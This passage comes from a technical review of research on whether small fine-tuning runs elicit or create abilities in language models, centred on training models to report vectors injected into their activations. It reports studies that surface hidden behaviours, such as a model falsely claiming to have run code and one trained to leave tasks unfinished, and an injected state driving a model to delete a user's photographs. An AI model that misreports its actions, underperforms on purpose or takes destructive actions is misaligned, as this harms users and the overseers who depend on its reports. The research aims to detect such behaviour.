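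Vergara-Browne and colleagues also retrained only the output layer, the matrix that converts the last internal state into scores for words. An earlier critique had used this method to test whether a model already has the knowledge for a task. On Olmo3-7B, the retraining produced neither short programs nor high accuracy, so the output layer alone did not explain why the pretrained model failed at mathematics.

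### Making existing answers more probable

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can produce rather than by how much training is used. A model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so they consider only its accessible support, the behaviours it can produce within a practical budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours already in this set more probable, while creation adds new ones to it.

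Their mathematics borrows the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against high entropy. Let *p₀(y|x)* be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *R(x,y)* be the reward for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities *q* that earn a high average reward without moving far from *p₀*, and a number β sets the price of moving. The best solution is

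*q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)*,

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training on demonstrations fits the same formula if answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own output receive a higher reward.

Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. Training raises that probability to 13% with β = 0.2 and to 96% with β = 0.1. In both cases training only multiplies a probability that was already there, though an observer might well think the second model had acquired a new ability.

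Li and Liu distinguish four situations. The model may already produce the behaviour regularly, or so rarely that only repeated sampling finds it. The behaviour may lie behind a barrier, so that reaching it takes a series of unlikely steps. In the limiting case, the behaviour lies outside the accessible support, and the formula no longer applies. Li and Liu don't offer a unique way to measure the boundaries between these situations.

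In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. But a model that named it once in a thousand trials on average would still have about a 6% chance of never naming it in that many trials, so the result can't rule out that the answer was rare but reachable.

A more serious difficulty is that the injected vector is not part of the text. Suppose Qwen had said "pain" once in a thousand trials, whether the vector was for pain or for sadness. The answer "pain" would be within reach, and rewarding it only when the pain vector was present could raise its probability to 96% in those trials. This looks like elicitation on Li and Liu's definition, yet the untrained model's answers would have carried no information about which vector was present. The formula gives the target probabilities for training. For those probabilities to depend on the vector, the network needs an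 internal route from the vector to the answer, and the formula doesn't show whether that route existed before training.

### What a small update cannot store

The capacity argument is meant to rule out the possibility that training wrote the answers into the model. One hundred 16-bit parameters hold 1,600 bits, so they have at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible settings. Ten thousand arbitrary yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Almost none of these can have a setting of its own, so the update cannot store all the answers.

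It could still store a good deal about them. The simplest scheme would record 1,600 answers and guess the other 8,400, for an average accuracy of 58%. A better scheme spreads its errors over all the answers. Information theory shows that reproducing random yes-or-no answers with an error rate *e* takes at least 1 − *H(e)* bits per answer, where *H(e)* is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. With 0.16 bits per answer, the lowest possible error rate is about 27%. So 1,600 bits could in principle give about 73% accuracy, almost half of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The capacity limit alone therefore does not rule out stored answers as an explanation for a half-closed gap.

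Testing on unrelated new questions, as Deeb and Roger did, is a better safeguard against memorization because it works however large the update is. Ferrara's experiment needs this safeguard because a rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can hold about 2 million bits at 16 bits per number, which would be more than enough for the answers to 80 training tasks. The evidence against memorization comes from the 40 tasks held back for testing.

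Real updates probably store much less information than their size in bits allows. Donoway and colleagues found that small adapters did worse than full fine-tuning once they had to learn more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, or about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. At the elicitation rates, a 100-parameter adapter would start to do worse after 1 to 10 bits. This makes stored answers a less likely explanation than the 1,600-bit limit suggests.

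But a new connection may need very few bits. Suppose a model encodes a million different features and training has to connect one of them to the word "pain". Picking the feature takes about 20 bits. A simple new computation, such as picking two features and one of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for combining them, takes about 44 bits. Both fit into 1,600 bits many times over, so the capacity argument rules out neither a missing route nor new computation.

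The number of bits in an update doesn't measure what the update can do. A rank-1 LoRA adapter has almost exactly the form of a new route. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained such an adapter on Qwen2.5-32B. Each component of the adapter takes one weighted sum of the vector entering a matrix, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that sum, to the matrix's output. The weighted sum is a linear probe without the offset. If a linear probe can read an injected state at some layer, a single rank-1 component there could in principle read it too and add a vector that makes the right word more probable. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the component has only 8,192 trained numbers.

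One hundred scattered weights are much less suited to this, because each weight links one entry of an incoming vector to one entry of an outgoing vector, while a direction in the residual stream usually involves thousands of entries. Success with scattered weights is therefore better evidence of existing machinery than success with a rank-1 adapter. Repeating Ferrara's experiment with 100 random weights would be a harder test of the output-block hypothesis than the rank-16 adapter was, although training could also succeed by strengthening a weak existing route.

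### Budgets that disagree

The same training runs can look small or large depending on what the experimenter counts. The table is based on an assumed 32 bits per trained number for RoBERTa-Large and 16 for the others.

| Model and task | Training material | Trained numbers | Bits to store them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, paraphrases | About 3,700 sentence pairs | 207 | 6,624 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics by reinforcement learning | 7,500 problems, 90,000 graded attempts | 13 | 208 |
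| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning with a rank-1 adapter | 1,000 written solutions | Fewer than about 10 million | Up to about 160 million |

Of these runs, the rank-1 adapter used the fewest examples but trained by far the most numbers. The 13-number run did the reverse, using 90,000 attempts to train just 26 bytes of parameters.

The number of examples is a poor measure of training when some examples are much more informative than others, as Greenblatt and colleagues suggested is the case for written solutions and exam answers. The number of updates mainly measures computation. Going over the same 80 tasks twice doubles the updates but adds no new labels, and a higher learning rate can make each update change the model more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, which leaves out the search for it, so a very short program may have taken an enormous amount of computation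 to find.

The training method also matters. With the same 13 numbers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91% by reinforcement learning but only 83% by imitating worked solutions. Morris and colleagues found that imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation makes the model learn the wording of each solution, most of which doesn't affect whether the answer is right, while a reward depends only on the answer.

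### Cheap compared with what

A fine-tuning budget is informative when something else fails on the same budget. The easiest comparison to beat is an untrained network. Olmo3-7B reached 1.1% when trained from random weights, so the training material could not have taught school mathematics from nothing. But a network with random weights cannot read the question either, so beating it shows only that pretraining supplied something necessary, which could be anything from basic English to the whole ability.

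A smaller pretrained model is a stricter comparison. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 long written solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The 32-billion-parameter version gained much of the reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting solutions held back from training. Evidently the 29 solutions were not enough on their own, and the larger model already had something that the smaller ones lacked.

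That something could be a latent ability to reason, as the study suggests, or it could be a greater ability to learn. Aghajanyan and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both found that larger models generally need fewer trained numbers for a given task. The study showed that a rank-1 adapter also works on the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model did not succeed merely because it had more weights to train. But this doesn't separate the two explanations, because a better learner would also make better use of a small adapter. Measuring in bits can also be misleading. The smaller models' predictions improved, so by EDL they had learned something, but they solved no more problems.

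To compare how easily one model learns different tasks, researchers can also train it on an arbitrary task of the same form. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare situations. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters on examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and divided the resulting score by the score from training all the available parameters.

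An automated search had already found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. However, those two behaviours may have been slow to appear because developers normally train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs.

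A test on Google's Gemma 3 is less open to this objection. Some long conversations make Gemma write as if it were in distress. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought this out almost fully, while getting it to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence took at least 25%. The exact threshold is uncertain, because Kane and colleagues give 15% to 25% when comparing Gemma with other models.

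These differences appear only at intermediate budgets, because the model learns neither behaviour when too few parameters are trained and both when all of them are. A single successful run with a small adapter could fall anywhere in this range, so the run has to be repeated at several adapter sizes. The comparison can also miss a behaviour the model already has. Kane and colleagues had trained one model to leave tasks unfinished under certain prompts, yet it was slow to learn this behaviour when they fine-tuned 5% of its parameters. They have not measured how often the method gives a wrong result.

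For injected states, a control task could use the wrong words. Experimenters would train one copy of the model to answer "pain" and "sadness" for the two vectors, and another copy to answer "river" and "copper", with the same examples and adapter. If the correct words took far less training, the model probably already had some link between each vector and its name. If both pairs took about the same amount, the small budget would mostly reflect how easily an adapter can connect any readable vector to any word.

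## Training models to report states injected into them

In four recent studies, including Ferrara's pain study, researchers trained a model to report vectors they had added to its residual stream. A fairly small training run was enough to produce correct reports in all four. The trained models differed far more in how they responded to states not included in training.

### The injected-pain study

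The method came from an earlier paper, Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered one part of its internal computation and then asked it what had changed. The answers had to beat three comparisons. The first was sham trials, in which Ferrara altered nothing, so a model that always reported a change got no credit. The second was random vectors that disrupted the output as much as the real one, which tested whether the model noticed anything more specific than disruption. The third was an observer that saw only the model's visible text output. None of the eight models, which had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could tell altered trials from sham trials (AUROC 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5).

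The pain study applied this method to a vector with a definite meaning. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg built the pain vector by averaging a model's internal activity over descriptions of pain, subtracting the average for matched control sentences, and removing the main ways the control sentences differ from one another. Ferrara compared it with vectors of the same length for sadness and fear, and with three random vectors. Ferrara adjusted the lengths of the random vectors until they changed the model's next-token predictions as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%.

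The dose was the length of the injected vector divided by the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer. Ferrara used doses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, so at the highest dose the injected vector was 50% longer than average.

Each model did 120 neutral tasks, with the vector present while it read the task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked what had changed, without adding the vector to the question or the reply, so the model had to draw on the earlier positions. It could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. In two of the question's three wordings, Ferrara mentioned that researchers might have altered the model's activity, and in the third, Ferrara asked only how the model felt. The model answered the same questions in the text-only control. Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with adapters that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained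 to stop them denying feelings. The five versions gave 88,200 reports in total.

In 59 of the 60 combinations of model version, wording and dose, the models never named the injected pain. The exception was Llama at the highest dose, but it named pain about as often when given only the text. The smaller models chose the same answer with and without the vector in at least 98.7% of trials.

The adapters against denial directly test one version of the output-block hypothesis, that only a trained denial stops the report. With the adapter and the wording about an injected pattern, Qwen2.5-7B reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, up from 0%. But it gave the same answer in sham trials, and it never named pain. The trained denial therefore can't have been the whole explanation, though something else may have been blocking the report.

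The model may need to be in the state while it answers, so Ferrara repeated the test with the vector present throughout the question and the reply. At a dose of 0.6, at most 1.9% of reports named pain. At 1.5, the vector affected whatever Llama wrote. Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage presented as someone else's.

The injection also changed what the models did. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B two buttons, one that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. With the pain vector, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness vector and none in sham trials. So the injected state affected the model's choices even though it had no visible effect on the model's reports.

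The altered text can't account for the probe's 98% to 100% accuracy in telling pain from sadness, because the same kind of probe scored 58% to 77% when the model had only the text.

### What the trained reporter could name

Ferrara's rank-16 adapter changed the weights that control attention. Its training used identical transcripts containing the model's normal answer, written without any vector. Each of the 80 training tasks appeared in 19 conditions (six vectors at three doses, plus one sham), so the 960 updates drew on 1,520 pairs of task and condition.

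On 40 new tasks, the three smaller versions gave the right answer every time, even under a wording they had not seen in training. Qwen2.5-32B did the same, except that under the new wording it scored 98.6% on the random vectors. Without the adapter, the same models never named pain, sadness or fear on these transcripts.

This test used new tasks but the same vectors as training. A reporter could therefore score 100% by linking each of six vectors to an answer, without any general ability to report its states. To test for that ability, Ferrara trained reporters on pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and one random vector, then injected five vectors not used in training.

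The results depended partly on the angles between the vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows how the reporters answered under the wording they were trained on.

| State left out of training | Closest trained state in Qwen (cosine) | Qwen2.5-7B's usual answer | Llama-3.1-8B's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
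| Sadness | Pain (0.51) | Pain, every time | Pain, 80% |
| Anger | Fear (0.53) | Fear, 70% | Nothing, 51%; fear, 49% |
| Calm | None close | Nothing | Nothing |
| Music | Bread (0.17) | Joy | Nothing |
| A second random vector | None close | Nothing | Nothing |

Both reporters still scored 100% on the six trained vectors. On the five new ones, Qwen named the right state in 0% to 6% of trials, and Llama never did.

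A simplified reporter that has learned only six separate links would behave in much the same way. Suppose the trained vectors *v₁* to *v₆* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Suppose also that the adapter has learned to add a vector *uᵢ*, which favours the *i*-th answer, in proportion to how much of *vᵢ* is present. For any injected vector *v* of length 1, it then adds

*Σ (vᵢ · v) uᵢ*.

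If *v* is the pain vector, the adapter adds the full push towards "pain". If *v* is the sadness vector, whose cosine with pain is 0.51, the adapter adds about half of that push and little else, so the model says "pain". If *v* is nearly at right angles to all six, the adapter adds almost nothing and the model gives its default answer. This fits the whole table except Qwen's answer for music, since bread was closer than joy.

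However, the failure doesn't prove that the models lacked a more general way to report injected states. Ferrara points out that training never rewarded the names of the five missing states, so it may have taught the models not to use those answers. One result supports this. When asked to describe itself, a wording absent from its training, Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%.

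The answer format also affected whether training worked. Ferrara first asked Llama to answer with the letter of an option in a list that was reshuffled for each task. Llama failed to learn this in two runs, getting only 5% and 12.5% of sham trials right. When it could answer with the name of the state, it learned all six. An experimenter who had tried only letters might have concluded that the information was very hard for Llama to use.

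### Following the injected state through the layers

Ferrara also measured how far the information travelled in the untrained models. The vector was injected at the output of layer 16, so attention could not carry it to the position where the answer begins until layer 17. A probe at that position was used to identify which of seven conditions applied, where guessing would score 14%. In Llama, the probe scored 37% to 46% up to layer 16, using only cues in the altered text, and above 99% from layer 17 on, including 99.5% at the last layer. The change was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, from 72% to 79% before layer 17 to 81% to 95% from there on, with 84% at the last layer.

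So an untrained model already carries a readable trace of the injected state to the place where its answer forms. The trace had very little effect on the probability of the right answer. In Llama's output, injecting the ocean vector raised the log probability of the "ocean" option by 2.22 nats and injecting joy raised that of "joy" by 1.06, partly because of the altered text. Injecting pain lowered that of "pain" by 0.01.

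Next, Ferrara added the vector directly at the answer position, at several layers. Pain became the top answer in at most 5 of 60 trials in Llama and 1 of 60 in Qwen, which is no better than chance with eleven options. This test only roughly imitates the original condition, because adding a vector at one position doesn't reproduce everything that builds up there when the whole transcript is steered.

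Ferrara concludes that these experiments narrow the possibilities but don't settle whether the untrained models had a way to put the injected states into words that they weren't using, or had no way at all. The probe might be detecting a by-product that the model can't use as a description of its own state. An earlier step might also stop the model from forming the kind of representation that a report needs. Ferrara suggests copying the full difference between a steered and an unsteered run into an unsteered report, in both the untrained model and the trained reporter. If only the trained reporter could name the copied state, the copy must contain enough for a report, and the untrained model's difficulty would be in using it.

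### Training on five hundred concepts

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models on a much wider range of states, using vectors for 500 concepts such as "apple", "jumping" and "courage". Each vector was the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about" the concept, minus its average activity for 152 everyday words. Half of the training examples contained a concept that the model had to name. In another quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The rest contained either a random vector or no vector, and the correct answer in both cases was that the model had detected no injected thought.

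They trained rank-32 adapters on 6,828 of these examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions, for about 4,500 updates. They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training set. The table gives the results for five of the seven models.

| Model | Detection before training (%) | Detection after training (%) | Correct concept named after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
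| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

No trained model reported an injection when there was none.

Gemma detected fewer injections when the vectors were less similar to the original kind. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods, gave them all the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to the original kind. Gemma detected 91% of vectors with an average similarity of 0.86, 64% at 0.70, and only 1% at 0.29. They conclude that it had learned to recognize certain directions rather than disturbances in general. Training encouraged this by teaching the model to say "no injection" when the vector was random.

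### Evidence that training redirected an existing pathway

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also studied how an injected vector changes as it passes through Gemma. At each layer, they subtracted the residual stream of a normal run from that of a steered run. At layer 28, where they injected the vectors, these differences pointed in many directions. By layer 41, the last, they had turned towards one shared direction, and their average cosine with it had risen from about 0.2 to about 0.75.

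This change at the last layer is approximately *Av + b*, where *v* is the injected vector, *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. After fitting *A* and *b* to 140 concepts, Fonseca Rivera and Africa predicted the change for 28 others with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Adding the predicted change directly at the last layer gave a 0.50 probability of a detection report, the same as the full process. Adding the original vector there gave a probability of 0.33.

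Fonseca Rivera and Africa then switched off the adapter and repeated the analysis. A formula of the same form predicted the differences in the untrained model almost as well, with a cosine of 0.79. But the predicted differences pointed in a different direction, and adding them to the trained model did not trigger a report. They conclude that training redirected a mechanism the model already had instead of building a new one.

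This is weaker support for an output block than it may seem. Each layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so we would expect a disturbance to reach the last layer in some regular form whether or not the model can report it. In the untrained model, it arrived in a form that did not lead to a report. In the smoke detector example, a cable already ran from the detector to some part of the building, and the electrician rerouted its last stretch to the front desk.

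Training also lowered Gemma's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. With the adapter scaled down to 90% of its strength, the model kept its full detection rate but still scored only 33.2%. One would not expect this much damage if training only had to remove a single obstruction, though some of it may be an unrelated side effect of fine-tuning.

### Why the transfer results need not conflict

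The trained models in *Steering Awareness* could name most new concepts, while Ferrara's reporters could name almost no new states. The most obvious difference is the number and variety of trained states. The simplified reporter has nothing useful to add for most new vectors when it has six links, but with 500, a new vector is much more likely to resemble a mixture of trained ones. The vector for "violin", for example, might share components with those for other instruments, sounds and wooden objects. If the model represents related words in related ways, the links' combined effect could then favour "violin" even though it was in no training example.

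The new vectors in *Steering Awareness* were also made in the same way as the trained ones, with the same prompt and the same 152 words subtracted, so the two sets probably had a good deal in common. In the pain study, the vectors for calm and music and the second random vector were not close to any trained vector, while those for sadness and anger were close to trained vectors with different names. Being close to a trained vector helps a model detect an injected vector, but it can also lead the model to give the wrong name.

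Scoring therefore matters, because if Ferrara had asked only whether the model detected anything, sadness reported as pain would have counted as a success. Between 55% and 60% of Qwen's wrong answers about new states, and 21% to 26% of Llama's, named some other state and so would have counted as detections. Ferrara's earlier paper supports this explanation. In it, a model trained to give only a yes-or-no report was right on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials when tested with directions absent from its training.

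Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because *Steering Awareness* also required models to name concepts, and the best model did so in more than 70% of trials. Some vectors may be easier to put into words. A vector made from the prompt "Tell me about violins" may still favour the word "violin". Ferrara's pain vector, by contrast, never produced a word for physical pain when Llama had to complete sentences ending in "I feel:", though it did produce words such as "guilty" and "worthless". But the trained reporters also failed to name the music vector, which did produce words about music, so the small number of trained labels seems to have been part of the problem too.

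### Training a single added vector

An adapter can learn to respond differently to different injected vectors, so it is hard to rule out that the adapter itself created the path from the injected vector to the report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, trained something much simpler, a single vector *b* added to the output of one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They left all the original weights unchanged. Unlike Ferrara's models, Gemma could sometimes detect injected concepts without this training.

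The vector *b* was trained on 400 concepts, with 8,000 examples and 1,000 updates. Half of the examples contained an injected concept, which the model had to name. On 100 new concepts, the best vector trained this way raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which the model both detected and correctly named the concept by 54.7 points. The model still never reported an injection when there was none.

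The vector *b* is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether a concept was injected, or which one. Any difference between the model's answers must come from how the original weights respond to the injection. Training only a constant vector is a much tighter restriction than training a small number of parameters, because even a rank-1 adapter can read an injected vector and respond to it.

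A constant can still have a large effect by moving a component past a threshold. Suppose a component outputs max(0, *s* − 5), and an injection raises *s* from 1 to 3. The output is 0 in both cases, so later layers receive no information about the injection from it. If the constant *b* raises *s* by 4, the output is 0 without the injection and 2 with it. The injection raises *s* by 2 with or without *b*, so the component was already sensitive to it, and *b* only lets the difference reach the output.

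Macar and colleagues give two other reasons to think that *b* mainly amplifies components the model already had. Adding *b* improved detection even when they injected the concept at a later layer than *b*, and the overall pattern of which layers mattered stayed much the same. When they made the model begin its reply by saying it had detected a thought, so that it just had to name the concept, *b* improved its accuracy by only 21.9 points. They think *b* works mainly by making the model more assertive in its reports.

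Some of their other evidence complicates this. In the model without *b*, they had traced detection to features that favour the answer "No" unless an injection suppresses them. With *b* added, these features mattered less and others in later layers mattered more. So although the weights were the same, the model was not simply using the same mechanism more strongly. Even so, their study provides the best evidence among the four that a nearly complete route existed before the training.

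### A small model that fails before training

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.2-1B which sentence it was. The model had no apparent ability to do this before training. It was right in 9.6% of trials, where guessing gives 10%. After they trained a rank-16 adapter on examples of the same task, the model's accuracy rose to 60.6% with vectors for concepts it had not seen in training.

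They chose this task because yes-or-no questions had proved misleading, and a bias towards "Yes" can't help a model pick one sentence out of ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, injecting a vector made "Yes" a more likely answer to a question about an injected thought, but it did so equally for a question about whether humans can breathe underwater. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999.

The following comparison gives reason to doubt Hahami and colleagues' description of the training as unlocking a latent capacity. The amount of training given for the pain study is that of its main reporter, and the result on new states comes from Ferrara's separate transfer test.

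| Study and model | What was trained | Examples | Updates | Before training | On states left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B | Rank-16 adapter | 1,520 | 960 | 0% named | 0% to 6% named |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa, Qwen2.5-32B | Rank-32 adapter | 6,828 | About 4,500 | 7.9% detected | 95.5% detected |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | One vector | 8,000 | 1,000 | At most about 25% detected | 74.7 points higher |
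| Hahami and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Rank-16 adapter | 2,000 | 250 | 9.6% located | 60.6% located |

Llama-3.2-1B performed at chance before training, yet it needed the fewest updates. If a small number of updates were a reliable sign of an existing ability, it would be the most convincing case in the table. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the numbers of updates are not strictly comparable, which is also a reason not to treat them as a measure of what a model could already do.

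A simpler explanation is that an injected vector leaves an easily read trace of its position. Rubin and colleagues found such a trace even in networks with random weights and no question in the prompt. A probe placed just after a list of nine sentences identified the altered one in 31.5% of trials, and in 21.5% when another 256 tokens separated the probe from the list. Without an injection, it scored about 11%. If random weights can carry the location forward, Llama-3.2-1B probably carried it too, and 250 updates may have been enough to connect it to the answer.

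Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the training generalized to a task it had not included. They injected a vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which was stronger. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they describe as transfer. But guessing gives 50%, so the average only rose from below chance to about chance. At the best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the training had some effect under particular conditions.

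### The objection that training installs a special-purpose mechanism

Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests of introspection because fine-tuning "may solve the task by installing a task-specific mechanism". They illustrate the general problem with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state exceeds some threshold. The rule will be accurate if injections usually increase the norm. It responds to the model's internal state, but only by checking one quantity against a threshold, as a smoke detector does.

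They would be more impressed by a mechanism that recognized other kinds of abnormal processing, served other purposes such as deciding when to hedge, and responded to interventions even when the usual cue was missing. They tested untrained models with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some topic, which could put it in an unusual state without anyone directly editing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had some success at detecting real injections, often reported these prompts as injections too. Even when the models could also answer that the text had manipulated them, they could not reliably distinguish the prompts from injections.

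*Steering Awareness* answers part of the objection. Gemma rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, so it was not just measuring length. It also named the injected concept in 70% of trials where the surrounding text promoted a different one. But Gemma had been trained on random vectors, and no control used text that promoted a concept without an injection. The trained model may well have a special-purpose detector that covers many concepts.

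The best reply to the claim that training supplied the whole mechanism comes from Macar and colleagues' added vector. The mechanism has to respond to the injection, and a constant vector cannot do that alone, so their result makes the claim hard to defend. It doesn't show that the mechanism is general, since the model could have had a narrow detector for unusual vectors before this training began.

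### Transfer as a test

Testing a model on states it wasn't trained to report gives evidence that the size of the training budget can't. If a single block on output keeps the model from reporting many states, training it to report a few should let it report the others too, with their correct names. If training connects each state to its name separately, the model should either fail to report the others or give them the name of a nearby trained state. Ferrara's transfer results look much more like what separate connections would produce.

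Successful transfer is harder to interpret when the training was broad. After training on 400 or 500 concepts, a model may have learned a general method for turning vectors into names, so its success on new concepts doesn't prove that it had the method before. Transfer after training on only a handful of states would be much stronger evidence that it did. Researchers could train reporters on 5, 50 and 500 concepts, with the same number of updates, and compare how well they name the same set of new ones. The model should need fewer training concepts to do well if it already had a general method than if it had to learn one.

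Training that includes no injected states avoids the problem. Macar and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3.1 32B on 5,000 ordinary pairs of better and worse responses. Before this training, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. Afterwards, it reported one 14.4 points more often when there was one. When the better and worse responses were shuffled, the difference was only 0.6 points. The training pairs could not have taught the model what internal state an injected vector produces, or which name goes with it, so its sensitivity to injections must have come from elsewhere. The effect was small, though, and the model both detected and named the concept in only 7% of trials.

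Singh and colleagues describe a more striking case of transfer. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly assigned weights, such as how much ceiling height should count in choosing a flat, and then to report some of those weights accurately. This also improved its reports of preferences it already had, on subjects that neither round of training covered. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights inferred from its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. A short list of links between trained states and answers could not produce that improvement. But the model might have been recalling stored facts about its preferences, without observing the process that produced its choices.

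## Comparing training cost across different readers

To interpret how little training a readout needs, researchers can change the reader as well as the task or the amount of pretraining. They train the model that produced the activations and a second model on the same descriptions of those activations, then compare how many examples each needs. If the first model needs far fewer, the activations may already be in a form it can use. V-information depends on the reader, and this comparison measures that dependence in labelled examples.

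### Llama's features, explained by Llama and by other models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. They used features, which are directions in the residual stream found by an automatic method. Each feature tends to be active on one kind of text, such as the names of cities, and has a short description in a public database. They gave an explainer model the feature's vector in place of a word's vector, asked what kind of text activates the feature, and fine-tuned the explainer to answer with the description.

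The explainers were Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, a version tuned to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B. Li, Guo and colleagues used another language model to score how closely the explainers' answers matched the descriptions of 1,550 new features. A second score measured how well an answer predicted where the vector would be active in real text. The researchers also applied this second score to two kinds of vector absent from training: whole activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences.

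Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the four measures. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. Multiplying these percentages by the final scores gives approximate results out of 100. The table also includes an untrained Llama and a lookup method that copies the description of the most similar training vector.

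| Measure | Llama, untrained | Llama, 0.8% of data | Qwen, 0.8% of data | Lookup, 0.8% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the description | 40 | 54 | 25 | 32 |
| Prediction, new features | 36 | 36 | 10 | 19 |
| Prediction, whole activations | 43 | 44 | 10 | 21 |
| Prediction, differences | 21 | 26 | 8 | 14 |

Most of Llama's lead was there before any training. Training on about 32,000 descriptions improved its match with the reference descriptions by 14 points but barely changed two of the other three measures. The untrained scores are somewhat inflated because they take the best of five attempts with the vector at different strengths. Even so, they give more direct evidence than Llama's learning speed that it could already put many of these vectors into words. Qwen did worse than the lookup method on every measure, so with this much training it had barely begun to use the vectors.

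Li, Guo and colleagues estimate that self-explanation needs about a hundredth of the data that lookup does. But on the three prediction measures, the untrained Llama beat lookup even when lookup used the full training set, so for those measures the ratio is weak evidence of how fast Llama learns.

### The cost of translation

Qwen had to learn both what the vectors mean and how Llama's coordinates correspond to its own. Two separately trained models may represent cities equally well but in unrelated directions. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore added a matrix for each layer of Llama to convert that layer's vectors into Qwen's coordinates. They started the matrices with random values and trained them along with the rest of the model. A layer's 1,024 training vectors can span at most a quarter of its 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix can't learn from them how to convert the rest.

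Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 on matching the descriptions when its matrices were randomly initialised. In a second run, the researchers first fitted the matrices on ordinary text passed through both models, to bring the converted vectors close to the larger model's own. This step used no descriptions, and it raised the final score to 74.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.0 with the same kind of adapter, so translation accounted for about 10 of the 12 points separating it from the larger model's first score.

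For whole activations, pretraining the translation raised the 70B model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, well below the smaller model's 50.6. But the remaining gap isn't a clean measure of self-access, because the translation was rough. On one measure of similarity, the converted activations scored 21%, compared with 97% for the activations of Llama-3-8B, which needed no conversion.

Llama-3-8B also described the features about as well as the target did, scoring 77.0 against 76.2, even though it had never produced those activations. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored higher than Gemma-2-9B itself, at 57.1 against 43.5. So any reader that uses nearly the same coordinates as the target has the advantage, and one that follows instructions better can outperform the target.

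This is still relevant to access, since a model's later layers also use those coordinates. But the experimenters put each vector into the explainer's input. In normal operation, the model would have to carry the information to the answer itself, which it couldn't do without a route. Llama's head start is therefore good evidence that it can interpret the vectors once they arrive, but almost no evidence that they normally arrive. The task is harder for adapters trained on injected states, at least when the injection stops before the question.

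### Comparisons that need no translation

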